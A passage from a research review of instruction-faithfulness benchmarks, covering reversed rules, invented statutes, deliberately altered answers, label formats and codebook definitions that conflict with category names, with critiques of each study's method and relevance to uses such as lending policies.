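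TABLET shows that reversing a rule did not reliably reverse the predictions of Flan-T5 or Tk-Instruct. The two medians alone cannot confirm that biases from pretraining are the reason. Both figures are also dated. The reversal test did not include even the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable than any that Slack and Singh tested.

### Patients the model always got wrong

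Slack and Singh also tested the pretraining explanation by giving Flan-T5 a collected medical description and four demonstrations, using 30 random seeds for each of four diseases: Ebola, whooping cough, bronchiectasis and epiglottitis. The model misclassified some patients all 30 times. They then trained a logistic regression on 30 random resamples of the data, and it had fewer of these consistent errors. They concluded that the model's bias was the main cause, because the regression should also have failed on mislabelled or unusually hard cases.

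This shows that the errors were systematic and that four demonstrations did little to correct them. It is weaker evidence that the model failed to follow its instruction. The regression was trained on many labelled patients, whereas Flan-T5 was given a short list of symptoms written for the public. If a patient with bronchiectasis lacks the symptoms on the list, a model that applies the list faithfully will get that patient wrong every time. To tell whether the fault lies with the model or the list, one would have to check what the instruction implies for each case the model kept getting wrong.

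### The objection that a reversed rule is false

Five of the six reversed tasks are medical, and a reversed medical rule is usually false. A doctor who read a memo saying that patients with the classic signs of epiglottitis do not have it would suspect a typo. Perhaps a sensible model should too, in which case a high agreement rate would be a sign of good judgement.

Some researchers do score models this way. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the prompt contains demonstrations that follow an artificial rule, and then a question that calls for the real-world answer. A model that applies the artificial rule to that question fails. The main measure is

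$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}$$

where $N_R$ is the number of answers that match reality and $N_C$ the number that match the artificial rule.

The two kinds of test conflict less than they seem to. Questions in *When Context Misleads* fall outside the artificial rule's scope, while TABLET's prompts include a direction to use the instruction for the patient described. A model could do well on both by applying a rule only within the scope stated in the prompt.

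People who deploy a model need to know whether it will follow a rule they have changed. A hospital may change its criteria when a new variant of a disease causes different symptoms, and a lender may decide to accept borrowers whom most lenders turn away. Rules that contradict the model's prior expectation are also the ones most worth writing down, because a rule that agrees with it hardly changes the output. The same problem arises when a legislature amends a law. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in Korean law, reports that even recent models consistently struggle to recognise that a legal norm has changed.

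If a model has good reason to reject a rule, it can say so instead of silently overriding it.

Still, the objection limits what the TABLET figures mean. A model that resists applying a false medical rule might readily apply an odd but legitimate lending rule, so the agreement rate for the first is a poor guide to the second. The objection applies least to the wine task, because it matters little which label goes with which chemical profile. A result for that task alone would be more informative than a median over all six. Testing rules that are new to the model but not false would be better still.

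### What models predict without a rule

Judging how strongly a model resists a rule requires knowing what it would predict without the rule. Li, Xu and Li (2025) come close to measuring this in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*. Their test, STaDS, gives a model a professional role (such as bank credit risk analyst), an explanation of each column, and a table with the outcomes missing. The prompt tells the model to predict the outcomes "relying solely on your pre-trained knowledge". They tested nine models on 15 datasets, including German credit applications, criminal records and irises.

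Their penalised accuracy subtracts points if the model returns the wrong number of predictions or uses labels that do not exist:

$$\text{PenAcc} = \text{Acc} - \big(\alpha\,(1 - F_{\text{len}}) + \beta\, U\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{len}}$ is 1 when the model returns the requested number of predictions and falls as the count moves further from that number, $U$ is the share of invalid labels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing to these errors, while Llama 3 8B lost roughly 5 to 40 percent. Gemini did best on 10 of the 15 datasets.

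The models' prior expectations were a decent guide in some fields but a poor one in others. Without demonstrations, the best model on each dataset was 83 percent accurate on one set of consumer credit records and 82 percent on the criminal records, but only 66 percent on the German applications and 42 percent on a four-way rating of cars. With demonstrations, the best penalised accuracy rose by an average of 0.15.

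Li and colleagues also asked whether models use the inputs they claim to use. They had each model rank the columns by importance. Then they removed the columns one at a time and recorded how far performance fell:

$$\Delta_j = \text{Perf}(\mathcal{D}) - \text{Perf}(\mathcal{D} \setminus x_j)$$

This gives a second ranking, and the paper measures self-faithfulness as the correlation between the two. On the income data, the correlation was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini and −0.54 for Mistral 7B. The paper concludes that models are often accurate for reasons other than the ones they state.

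That may be true, but these correlations are weak support for it. With only 14 columns, none of the three differs from zero at the usual level of significance. Removing columns hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's performance, so the second ranking for that model is probably mostly noise, which would weaken any correlation with it. The method also detects reliance on a column only if removing the column changes accuracy. If a model bases its predictions on an uninformative column, removing that column could change many of its answers but leave its accuracy about the same.

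STaDS does not test instruction faithfulness, since its prompts contain no rule to follow, but it could quite easily be adapted to do so. Three of its datasets, the MONK's problems, are artificial, and a short logical formula generates their labels. The best zero-shot accuracy on them was between 58 and 67 percent, which is unsurprising because the models had to guess the formula. If one prompt stated the formula and another stated a different one, the change in the models' answers would measure faithfulness on a task where they have few expectations.

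On well-known datasets, a model's prior expectations may include the answers themselves. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows from all classes but one and asked it to label rows from the missing class. All eight conventional methods scored zero on this task because they learn only from the labelled rows, which never include the missing label. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for the breast cancer and iris data, and to a large extent for the wine and bank data. Garnelo and Czarnecki consider this direct evidence of memorisation, but general knowledge could also explain some of it, because a model that sees only benign tumours in the prompt might guess that very different ones belong to a second class. Either way, the labels came from outside the prompt. TABLET's reversal test used public breast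 cancer and wine data, so a model tested that way today might stick to the original answers because it remembers them, a problem that private data such as a bank's records would avoid.

### Invented laws and altered policies

The statutes of a fictional country avoid both difficulties, since they cannot be false and no model has memorised how they apply. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes an early experiment by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme in which GPT-3 had trouble with simple synthetic statutes, although it had some prior knowledge of the real American ones.

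*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models of late 2025 on much harder material. Experts wrote 500 long documents containing knowledge that the models could not have learned in training. Some describe invented legal systems with precedents, and others alter real rules or definitions. The 1,899 tasks require a model to apply a document, for instance by deciding a court case. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. Without the documents, the rate fell below 1 percent, so guesses from prior knowledge contributed almost nothing.

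These scores make the models look worse than they are, because an answer must meet every grading criterion and a task has 16.6 of them on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92 percent of the time would solve only about 25 percent of tasks. The requirements seem fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a follow-up, examined about 17,500 "specification items" and traced 95.5 percent to something in the task or its document. It found that only 0.4 percent were impossible for a model to derive.

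Scores were higher on the tasks most like applying a lender's policy. In the legal and regulatory group, where a model has to find the right provision and apply it, every model solved more than 29 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent. Giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and arguments, was much harder.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors, and a single answer could contain several kinds. Depending on the model, 55 to 66 percent involved ignoring part of the document and 60 to 66 percent involved misapplying it. Better models ignored the document less often but misapplied it about as often. A lender would need a different fix for a model that misapplies an unfamiliar rule than for one that falls back on a familiar rule.

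CL-bench cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar rules. Its inputs average more than 10,000 tokens, and a model might do just as badly with a real statute of that length. *MemoReason* (2026) likewise criticizes several earlier tests for comparing real and fictitious material using different questions. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, the real and fictitious versions of a task have to match in everything except the altered content.

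*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares models' answers to the same kinds of questions about a database and a matched copy containing counterfactual values, so it alters facts instead of rules. Models could often read a single altered cell correctly. On questions that required longer reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 20 points lower on the altered copy, and the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B about 32 points lower. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. It is most informative for models that do well on the original data, because a model that already fails there has little room to score lower. Good results on material that agrees with training are therefore weak evidence that a model follows what it is given. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90 and 100 percent on causal questions when the prompt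 reinforced what they already knew, but scenarios that contradicted it were harder.

Tests of altered policies can also change the facts of a case instead of the policy. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Certo, a small model from their company that scores possible actions instead of writing text. They built pairs of cases that differ in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and the request is late in only one of the cases. One version of Certo chose correctly in both cases for 30 percent of 150 new pairs before training on such pairs, and for 98.7 percent afterwards.

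This result may not reflect rule-following, because the policy stayed the same within each pair and only the facts changed. A model that had learned to refuse late requests would get both cases right without reading the policy. On 36 decisions under real, human-written rules, this version of Certo got half right both before and after the training.

Rajput and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe a control they have not yet run. It keeps the facts and possible actions fixed and changes only the stated rule, so that the correct action changes. It also includes runs with the rule deleted and with the rules shuffled. For the payment policy, the control would keep the late request unchanged but rewrite the policy to allow late requests. A model that still refuses the payment is not applying the new policy. If it also refuses with the policy deleted, it probably did not need the original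 policy to reach that decision.

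## Familiar tasks with an unusual answer requested

A tester can choose a task that the model already does well and change only the answer it should give. The model might have to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, name the opposite of a review's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. These requests don't involve unfamiliar rules or require the model to accept anything false about the world. If the model gives the right answer under the usual instruction and repeats it when told to give a different one, ignorance cannot explain the failure.

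### Opposite answers from five sizes of one model

Farajidizaji and Raina ran this test in July 2026 on five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a post-training recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect size. The researchers used three datasets for each of the three tasks, 9,393 items in total, and worded each instruction three ways. The table shows the mean IFFR, the percentage of originally correct answers that a model repeated despite the unusual instruction.

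| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick a wrong option** | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| **Give the opposite sentiment** | | | | | |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
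| FinancialPhraseBank | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| **Return twice the answer** | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The sentiment results show most clearly that a model can do a task well and still fail to follow instructions about it. Under the usual instruction, the smallest model was 82 to 93 percent accurate, not far below the largest at 90 to 99 percent. But when told to give the opposite of the true sentiment, the smallest model almost always gave the true one, while the largest rarely did.

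A model can have a low IFFR without understanding the request. Picking among four options at random would give an IFFR of 25 percent, which is what the 9-billion-parameter model scored on the reading questions. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as a success, including a failed attempt at doubling, so the 2-billion-parameter model may have complied much less often than its IFFR of 24 percent on MAWPS suggests. Noise may also explain why the smallest model did better than the next one up on all three multiple-choice sets. It originally answered only 57 to 70 percent of those questions correctly, and answers a model is unsure of can change with any change to the prompt.

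IFFR also rose between 4 and 9 billion parameters on two of the sentiment sets, contrary to the trend. For this task, Farajidizaji and Raina ran the smaller models themselves and used a commercial service for the two largest, so more than size changed at that point. The results for these middle sizes also depended heavily on the wording.

The rise on MultiArith is harder to dismiss. The largest model solved about 175 of the 180 problems and gave the undoubled answer to about 31 of those, while the 9-billion-parameter model solved about 141 and gave the undoubled answer to about 7 of those. Part of the difference could come from the problems that only the largest model could solve, since a model that has to answer without showing its work may manage a difficult sum but not the doubling.

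### What the first token leaves out

For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the scores for the first token of the response. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this method suited older models, many of which followed instructions too poorly to write a readable answer. Instruction-tuned models can write one, but the written answer may not match the label with the highest score. If the response begins "My answer is C", the first token is "My", and the scores for the letters at that position may reveal little about which letter the model will write.

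*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the answers that instruction-tuned models write, and concluded that the scores "heavily" misrepresent those answers, especially when a refusal is likely. Farajidizaji and Raina's prompts asked for a single letter or word and ended with "Answer:", which should make mismatches rarer.

The lack of reasoning probably matters more. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode, and even in arithmetic, where the models did write out an answer, they told them not to explain it. In one version of the prompt, they told the model to determine the correct option carefully and then select a different one, but it had to do both before producing its first token. The results therefore apply to a lender that runs a small model without reasoning to save money, but may not apply when the same model can work through the request first.

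### Reasoning before a deliberately wrong answer

*Inverse IFEval* suggests that reasoning helps a great deal. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, covering eight kinds of counterintuitive request. In one kind, the model gets a list of easy questions and has to answer a set number wrongly, such as exactly five out of ten. Other models grade the responses, and their grades matched those of human experts about 98 percent of the time. The table gives some scores for deliberately wrong answers, where higher is better.

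| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 | 13.6 |

The two Qwen3 models have the same number of parameters, but only the "Thinking" one reasons before it answers. They are separate releases and may differ in other ways. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a single model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off, also did better on the full test with reasoning on. However, GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model and did very badly, so reasoning does not guarantee a good result.

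Models that follow ordinary format requests well can do poorly when asked for an unusual answer to a familiar task. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests checkable requirements such as word limits, but at least eight places lower on *Inverse IFEval*. The failures seem to come more from inconsistency than from inability. When the researchers sampled 32 responses to each question and counted only the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or higher. A user who gets only one response cannot rely on it being that good.

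The overall score measures more than compliance, because some of the eight categories contain no unusual instruction. In "question correction", the model gets a flawed problem, such as a sum whose correct answer is missing from the options, and should point out the flaw. Claude 4 Opus scored only 29.6 percent in this category in English. In one case it found that no option was right but chose one anyway. This is a fault, but arguably one of following the question's format too closely.

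Newer models have not clearly improved. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives GPT-5 an overall score of 78.9 on *Inverse IFEval*, while the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives its successor, GPT-5.2, 72.3, although GPT-5.2 did better on a test of graduate-level science. The cards' scores for models that appear in both differ by only about a point, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain a gap of more than six. Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's own Seed models scored about 80. ByteDance staff helped create *Inverse IFEval*, which is a reason for some caution about the Seed scores.

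### Changing a correct answer before giving it

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, found large performance losses even though they let models write out their reasoning. They took questions from five knowledge and reasoning datasets and asked for something other than the letter of the correct option, such as the option's text in capitals or spelled backwards, the option plus one if it was a number, or the incorrect options in sorted order. They tested 19 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and required each answer to match the expected output exactly.

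GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, chose the correct letter 81 percent of the time. Its score was 32 points lower both when it had to alter the text of the answer and when it had to change a number. Llama 3.1 405B chose the correct letter slightly more often, 83 percent of the time, but its score fell more than GPT-4o's in every category of instruction, by 39 to 45 points.

Some of these losses have causes other than failure to comply. Models process text as tokens, not letters, so spelling a phrase backwards is hard for them even when they attempt it. Adding one to a number is easy, but questions with numerical answers may be harder than the average question in the baseline. Printing the text of the correct option instead of its letter requires almost no extra skill, yet some models kept printing the letter. Results on this task were erratic, with Qwen2.5-14B losing 20 points, Qwen2.5-32B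 losing 1, and Qwen2.5-7B gaining 11.

Murthy and colleagues also included "distractor" instructions, which do not apply to the question being asked. For example, an instruction to write numerical answers in words should make no difference when the answer is "photosynthesis". Performance still fell, by 10 to 15 percent for the strongest models on most distractors and by about 35 percent on those that involved reversing text or changing its case. These results suggest that adding a special rule for self-employed applicants to a lender's instructions could alter decisions about everyone else.

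*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tries to locate such failures more precisely. Its prompts contain two conflicting tasks, one of which has priority. When a model's output matched neither task, the researchers checked whether the model had recognised both tasks, chosen the right one, and carried it out correctly. In eight of nine models, the most common failure was that the model stated the right choice but then did the task wrong. An incorrect output is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored its instruction, unless the output is exactly what the model would have produced without the instruction. IFFR is useful because it counts only such outputs.

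### The same answer under a different label

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* tested an even simpler instruction. The model has to respond with the label of the correct option and nothing else. Only the labels change, from letters to numbers or Roman numerals. The study tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Average accuracy was 63.1 percent with numbers, 42.2 percent with letters and 32.6 percent with Roman numerals. The gap between numbers and Roman numerals averaged about 30 percentage points but varied widely between models.

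| Model | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I, II, III, IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 13.1% | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3B | 55.9% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 70B (one of two versions) | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |

Phi-3 must have kept at least some of its knowledge when the labels changed from numbers to letters. The scoring required an exact match, so "B. Kidney" would count as wrong when the expected answer was "B". Many models also answered with a number when the options had letters or Roman numerals. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 7 of the 20 models gave a permitted label more than 80 percent of the time, but 13 did when numbers also counted as permitted.

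These failures to follow the format are easier to handle than a wrong option. A lender's software could reject "2" when it expects "B", or convert it. The researchers also compressed the models to fit on one graphics card and tested the largest ones on only about 700 of the MMLU questions. Neither shortcut seems likely to explain why a model scored 81 percent with one set of labels and 8 percent with another.

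In another experiment, the researchers deleted the text of the options, leaving only the labels. Guessing among the labels would be right 25 percent of the time, but the models averaged 13.9 percent when the labels were letters because they so often gave something other than a permitted label. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* treats this as proof that models cannot carry out a simple directive. That seems too strong, because a model that replied that the options were blank would also be marked wrong, though that reply would be more helpful than a guess.

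### Size, family and training

Within one family, larger models usually comply better. Murthy and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 show this even after accounting for differences in knowledge. When the models had to modify their answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter version lost about 90 percent of its baseline score, and the loss shrank with every increase in size, to 37 percent at 72 billion. The 14-billion version lost 53 percent, although it chose the correct letter almost as often as the 72-billion version (75 versus 81 percent). The Llama 3 models followed the same pattern up to 70 billion parameters.

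The main exceptions come from formatting and from comparisons between families. Llama 3B was far steadier than Llama 70B when the labels changed. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* shows Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, effectively tied with Gemini 3 Pro on *Inverse IFEval*, at 80.9 to 79.6. Ai2 reports that scores on IFBench, its test of unfamiliar format requirements, cluster sharply by model family. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku scored in the same narrow range as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

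This suggests that post-training matters at least as much as size once models are reasonably large. It would also explain how a developer's newer model can be more capable but less compliant. For some sensitive content, larger models deviate from instructions more often than smaller ones.

### Odd requests and ordinary ones

Hardly anyone needs a model to deliberately get five out of ten easy questions wrong. *Inverse IFEval* acknowledges that its requests may have no practical use, but compares them to IQ test puzzles, which also differ from everyday tasks yet still measure a general ability. This comparison depends on evidence that the scores predict something beyond the test itself. Psychologists have studied this for IQ tests for a century, but nobody has done similar work for reversed instructions.

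The *Seed2.0 Model Card* allows a rough check because it gives nine models' scores on several tests. Their *Inverse IFEval* scores have a correlation of about 0.89 with their scores on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of earlier requests in a long conversation. The correlation with CL-bench, where a model has to apply rules from an unfamiliar document, is about −0.14. Nine models from four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true correlation with CL-bench could be moderately positive or negative. Still, CL-bench is much closer to applying a lender's policy, and the models that handled odd requests best were not noticeably better on CL-bench.

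Ordinary requests are also more complicated than most tests. *ComplexIF* (2026) notes that users often set many requirements at once and spread them over several turns, and that earlier requirements still apply in later turns. Most tests, it adds, contain only one or two requirements in a single turn. A model could reliably invert a sentiment label but fail to apply one of eight conditions in a lending policy.

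Tests that request an unusual answer are probably more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. If a model keeps giving the correct option when plainly told to pick another, a lender has good reason to doubt that it will apply an unusual debt limit. A model that passes may only be reversing its usual answer, so the lender still has to test the debt limit itself.

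## Category definitions against category names

If a lender defines "good" employment as at least two years in a job, a model that goes by the ordinary meaning of "good" will wrongly give that rating to a nurse who has been in a new job for 18 months. Much of the research on such conflicts between a category's name and its definition comes from political science, where researchers sort large numbers of news reports and speeches into categories with ordinary names and very specific definitions.

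### How "protest" becomes a rule

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of a protest in four codebooks. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project requires at least three participants and excludes events where participants are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent events. Two of the four codebooks count labour strikes and two exclude them. Each definition suits a different research question, but the same news report can count as a protest under one and not under another.

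People hired to apply the category "protest" soon ask whether strikes count, and the researcher has to decide. A model given only the category's name returns a plausible label even if the researcher has not decided, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently.

In an earlier paper, *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) proposed a standard format for codebooks that both people and models can read. Each entry has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what to include and exclude, and sometimes examples. In their version of BFRS, a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. A fight between students and police is usually a "violent political demonstration", although many English speakers would call it a riot.

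A model can get most cases right under such a codebook from its training alone, because a category's name, such as "riot", and its definition usually lead to the same label. Some of the errors that Halterman and Keith found in the output of Mistral-7B, a small open model, seem to come from relying on the name instead of the definition. The model labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the entry for welfare explicitly excludes education. It also labelled a report "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence but the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

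### Elephants at a riot

A single error could be a lapse, so Halterman and Keith devised seven behavioural tests. Four of them need no human-labelled data. They check whether the model returns only permitted labels, names the right category when given its definition from the codebook, labels the codebook's own examples correctly, and makes the same predictions when the entries are reordered.

The other three tests compare predictions with human labels. The first adds two things: a note in one category's description that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence in the document about supporting elephants. The model should drop the category only when both additions are present, and it passes only if it is right in all four combinations. The second test replaces the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and the third swaps the names among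 the definitions.

On BFRS, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B matched copied definitions and examples to their labels well. They did poorly on the elephant test, and their accuracy fell when the category names were neutral or swapped. They could evidently find a definition in the prompt but did not reliably use it to classify a document. The elephant test is the most convincing of the seven tests because the names keep their usual meanings and training gives a model no particular bias about elephants at riots. But the added sentence is so out of place that a model might treat it as noise.

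Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see which ones mattered. Most removals lowered performance, but Mistral-7B scored higher with label names alone than with names and definitions.

### Attaching every definition to another name

Mishra and colleagues extend the swapped-name test in an audit that measures definition adherence. They move each codebook entry to its new name, leave its clarifications and examples unchanged, and give the model the rearranged codebook without demonstrations.

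The table shows the percentage of outputs that match the moved definition, the original label, another valid label or none. The Mistral-7B figures are averages over all ten rearrangements, while Llama-3.3-70B labelled only 200 documents per dataset under one rearrangement.

| Dataset | Model | Definition | Original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events (8 categories) | Mistral-7B | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
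| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Political violence (12) | Mistral-7B | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Party platforms (49) | Mistral-7B | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.0 |

Both models matched the original label more often than the definition on every dataset. The larger model followed the definitions more often than the smaller one on two of the three datasets, but it never followed them on the party platforms.

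The high original-label agreement on protest events is less impressive than it looks because one category is so common. Halterman and Keith report that always guessing this category gives a weighted F1 (an average across categories that gives more weight to common ones) of 0.51, which implies that about 65 percent of the reports belong to it. A model that always chose that category's name would therefore match the original label more often than Mistral-7B did. The low definition adherence is more informative, because a model that applied the rearranged codebook would have given most of those reports a new name.

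Mistral-7B did not simply ignore the definitions, either. Rearranging them disrupted its answers without leading it to the right names. On political violence, its weighted F1 was about 0.45 when the prompt listed only the category names. If it had relied on the names alone in the audit, its agreement with the original labels should have stayed near that level, but it was 21 percent.

### Fine-tuning on the old labels

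Researchers can try to improve a model's accuracy by training it further on documents that people have already labelled. In Halterman and Keith's experiments, this fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on political violence from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues tested whether such gains come from better use of the definitions. They fine-tuned two models on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit with the same documents and rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

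| Dataset | Mistral-7B, definition | Mistral-7B, original label | Llama-3.1-8B, definition | Llama-3.1-8B, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | −3.9 | +10.8 | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Political violence | −0.2 | +29.4 | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Party platforms | −0.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Accuracy under the ordinary codebook improved in all six cases, and so did agreement with the original labels when the definitions had been moved. Definition adherence fell for both models on protest events. It rose reliably only for Llama on party platforms, where the gain was less than half the gain in agreement with the original labels.

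This is to be expected, because every training label follows the same pairing of names and definitions. A model can therefore learn to predict the labels without checking which definition stands under which name. If a lender fine-tunes a model on past decisions and then shortens the employment requirement from two years to one, the model may keep requiring two years. Testing the model on past decisions would not reveal the problem, because they all follow the old rule.

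### Definitions and demonstrations in conflict

Demonstrations also match texts to category names, and they can do so differently from the definitions. For each document, Mishra and colleagues put the 8 to 20 most similar training texts in the prompt with their labels. They then swapped two common names, such as "protest" and "rally" or "assassination" and "terrorism", in the definitions, in the demonstration labels, or in both, without changing the texts. The table shows weighted F1 for Mistral-7B and then Llama-3.3-70B.

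| Definitions | Demonstration labels | Scored against | Party platforms | Protest events | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original names | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Original | Swapped | Original names | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped names | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.39 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped names | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.79 |

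When only the definitions changed, the models mostly kept labelling texts by the usual meanings of the category names. About half of the political violence reports belong to the two swapped categories, so Mistral-7B's score of 0.37 is roughly what it would get if it handled the other half as usual and never followed the swapped definitions. Relabelling the demonstrations to match the swapped definitions doubled the score. The effect was larger when every definition moved to a new name. Mistral-7B then scored below 0.03 with the old demonstration labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 with matching ones. The differences are smaller for party platforms, mainly because the swapped pair covers only about 18 percent of the sentences.

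The models can therefore adopt an odd pairing of names and definitions, but success with matching demonstrations does not show that they apply the definitions. Mishra and colleagues also classified each document without a language model, by taking a vote among the labels of the retrieved texts. On party platforms and political violence, the vote achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that demonstrations gave Mistral-7B, so the model could have done nearly as well by copying the most common label in its demonstrations.

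The category names also influenced the models' answers. When the definitions and demonstrations conflicted on protest events, replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers raised the score for following the definitions from 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral-7B and from 0.28 to 0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B. The same change made little difference on political violence.

Category names can even produce effects that might be credited to the definitions. With only swapped demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored about 0.37 against the original protest labels. Adding a list of the category names raised the score to 0.59, while adding the full codebook instead raised it to 0.57. The definitions apparently didn't make the model any more resistant to the swapped demonstrations than the names alone did.

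### Richer codebooks and reordered entries

Better codebooks improve models' predictions, even though models seem to make little use of definitions. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, using PLOVER, a codebook for what one political actor does to another. PLOVER distinguishes between announcing an action, carrying it out and ending it. An activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is making a threat, one who holds the strike is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. A model that chooses a category from the words "hunger strike" alone will get at least two of the three wrong.

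In a test of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples in 15 categories, the mean macro-F1 (which gives every category equal weight) was 0.457 with only the category names. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a richer codebook with worked examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. When the task was only to distinguish cooperation from conflict, the gain was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.914, presumably because a model can infer most of what it needs from the names.

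Yet reversing the order of the entries in the richer codebook changed 21.2 percent of predictions on a subset of 312 examples. No name or definition changed, and the models always chose their most likely answer, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. Accuracy was almost the same in both orders, at 61.9 and 62.5 percent, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the changed predictions. With the shorter codebook, reversal changed 25.5 percent of predictions, so the extra guidance made the models slightly less sensitive to order.

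When He and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral labels, the models reached a weighted F1 of 0.57 with short definitions and 0.52 with the richer codebook, but only 0.15 with demonstrations and no definitions. This is good evidence that small models can use definitions when the names have no competing meaning. When the researchers attached the familiar names to the wrong definitions, scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the method. In one case, the researchers had put the definition of a threat under "aid", but a model still answered "threaten" for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

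The scores for reassigned names probably make the failure look worse than it was, because the instruction and some definitions still contained the original names, as He and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the instruction stated that convicting and arresting someone is coercion, so a model could lose points for obeying it.

The audit by Mishra and colleagues probably has a similar flaw, because they moved the definitions to different names without rewriting them. The BFRS definition of a riot begins "A riot is", so it would look like a misprint under the name "assassination". A cleaner test would remove the old names from the definitions before moving them.

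### Realistic changes of definition

In practice, two projects sometimes use the same word for slightly different things. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with nine models and several datasets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content.

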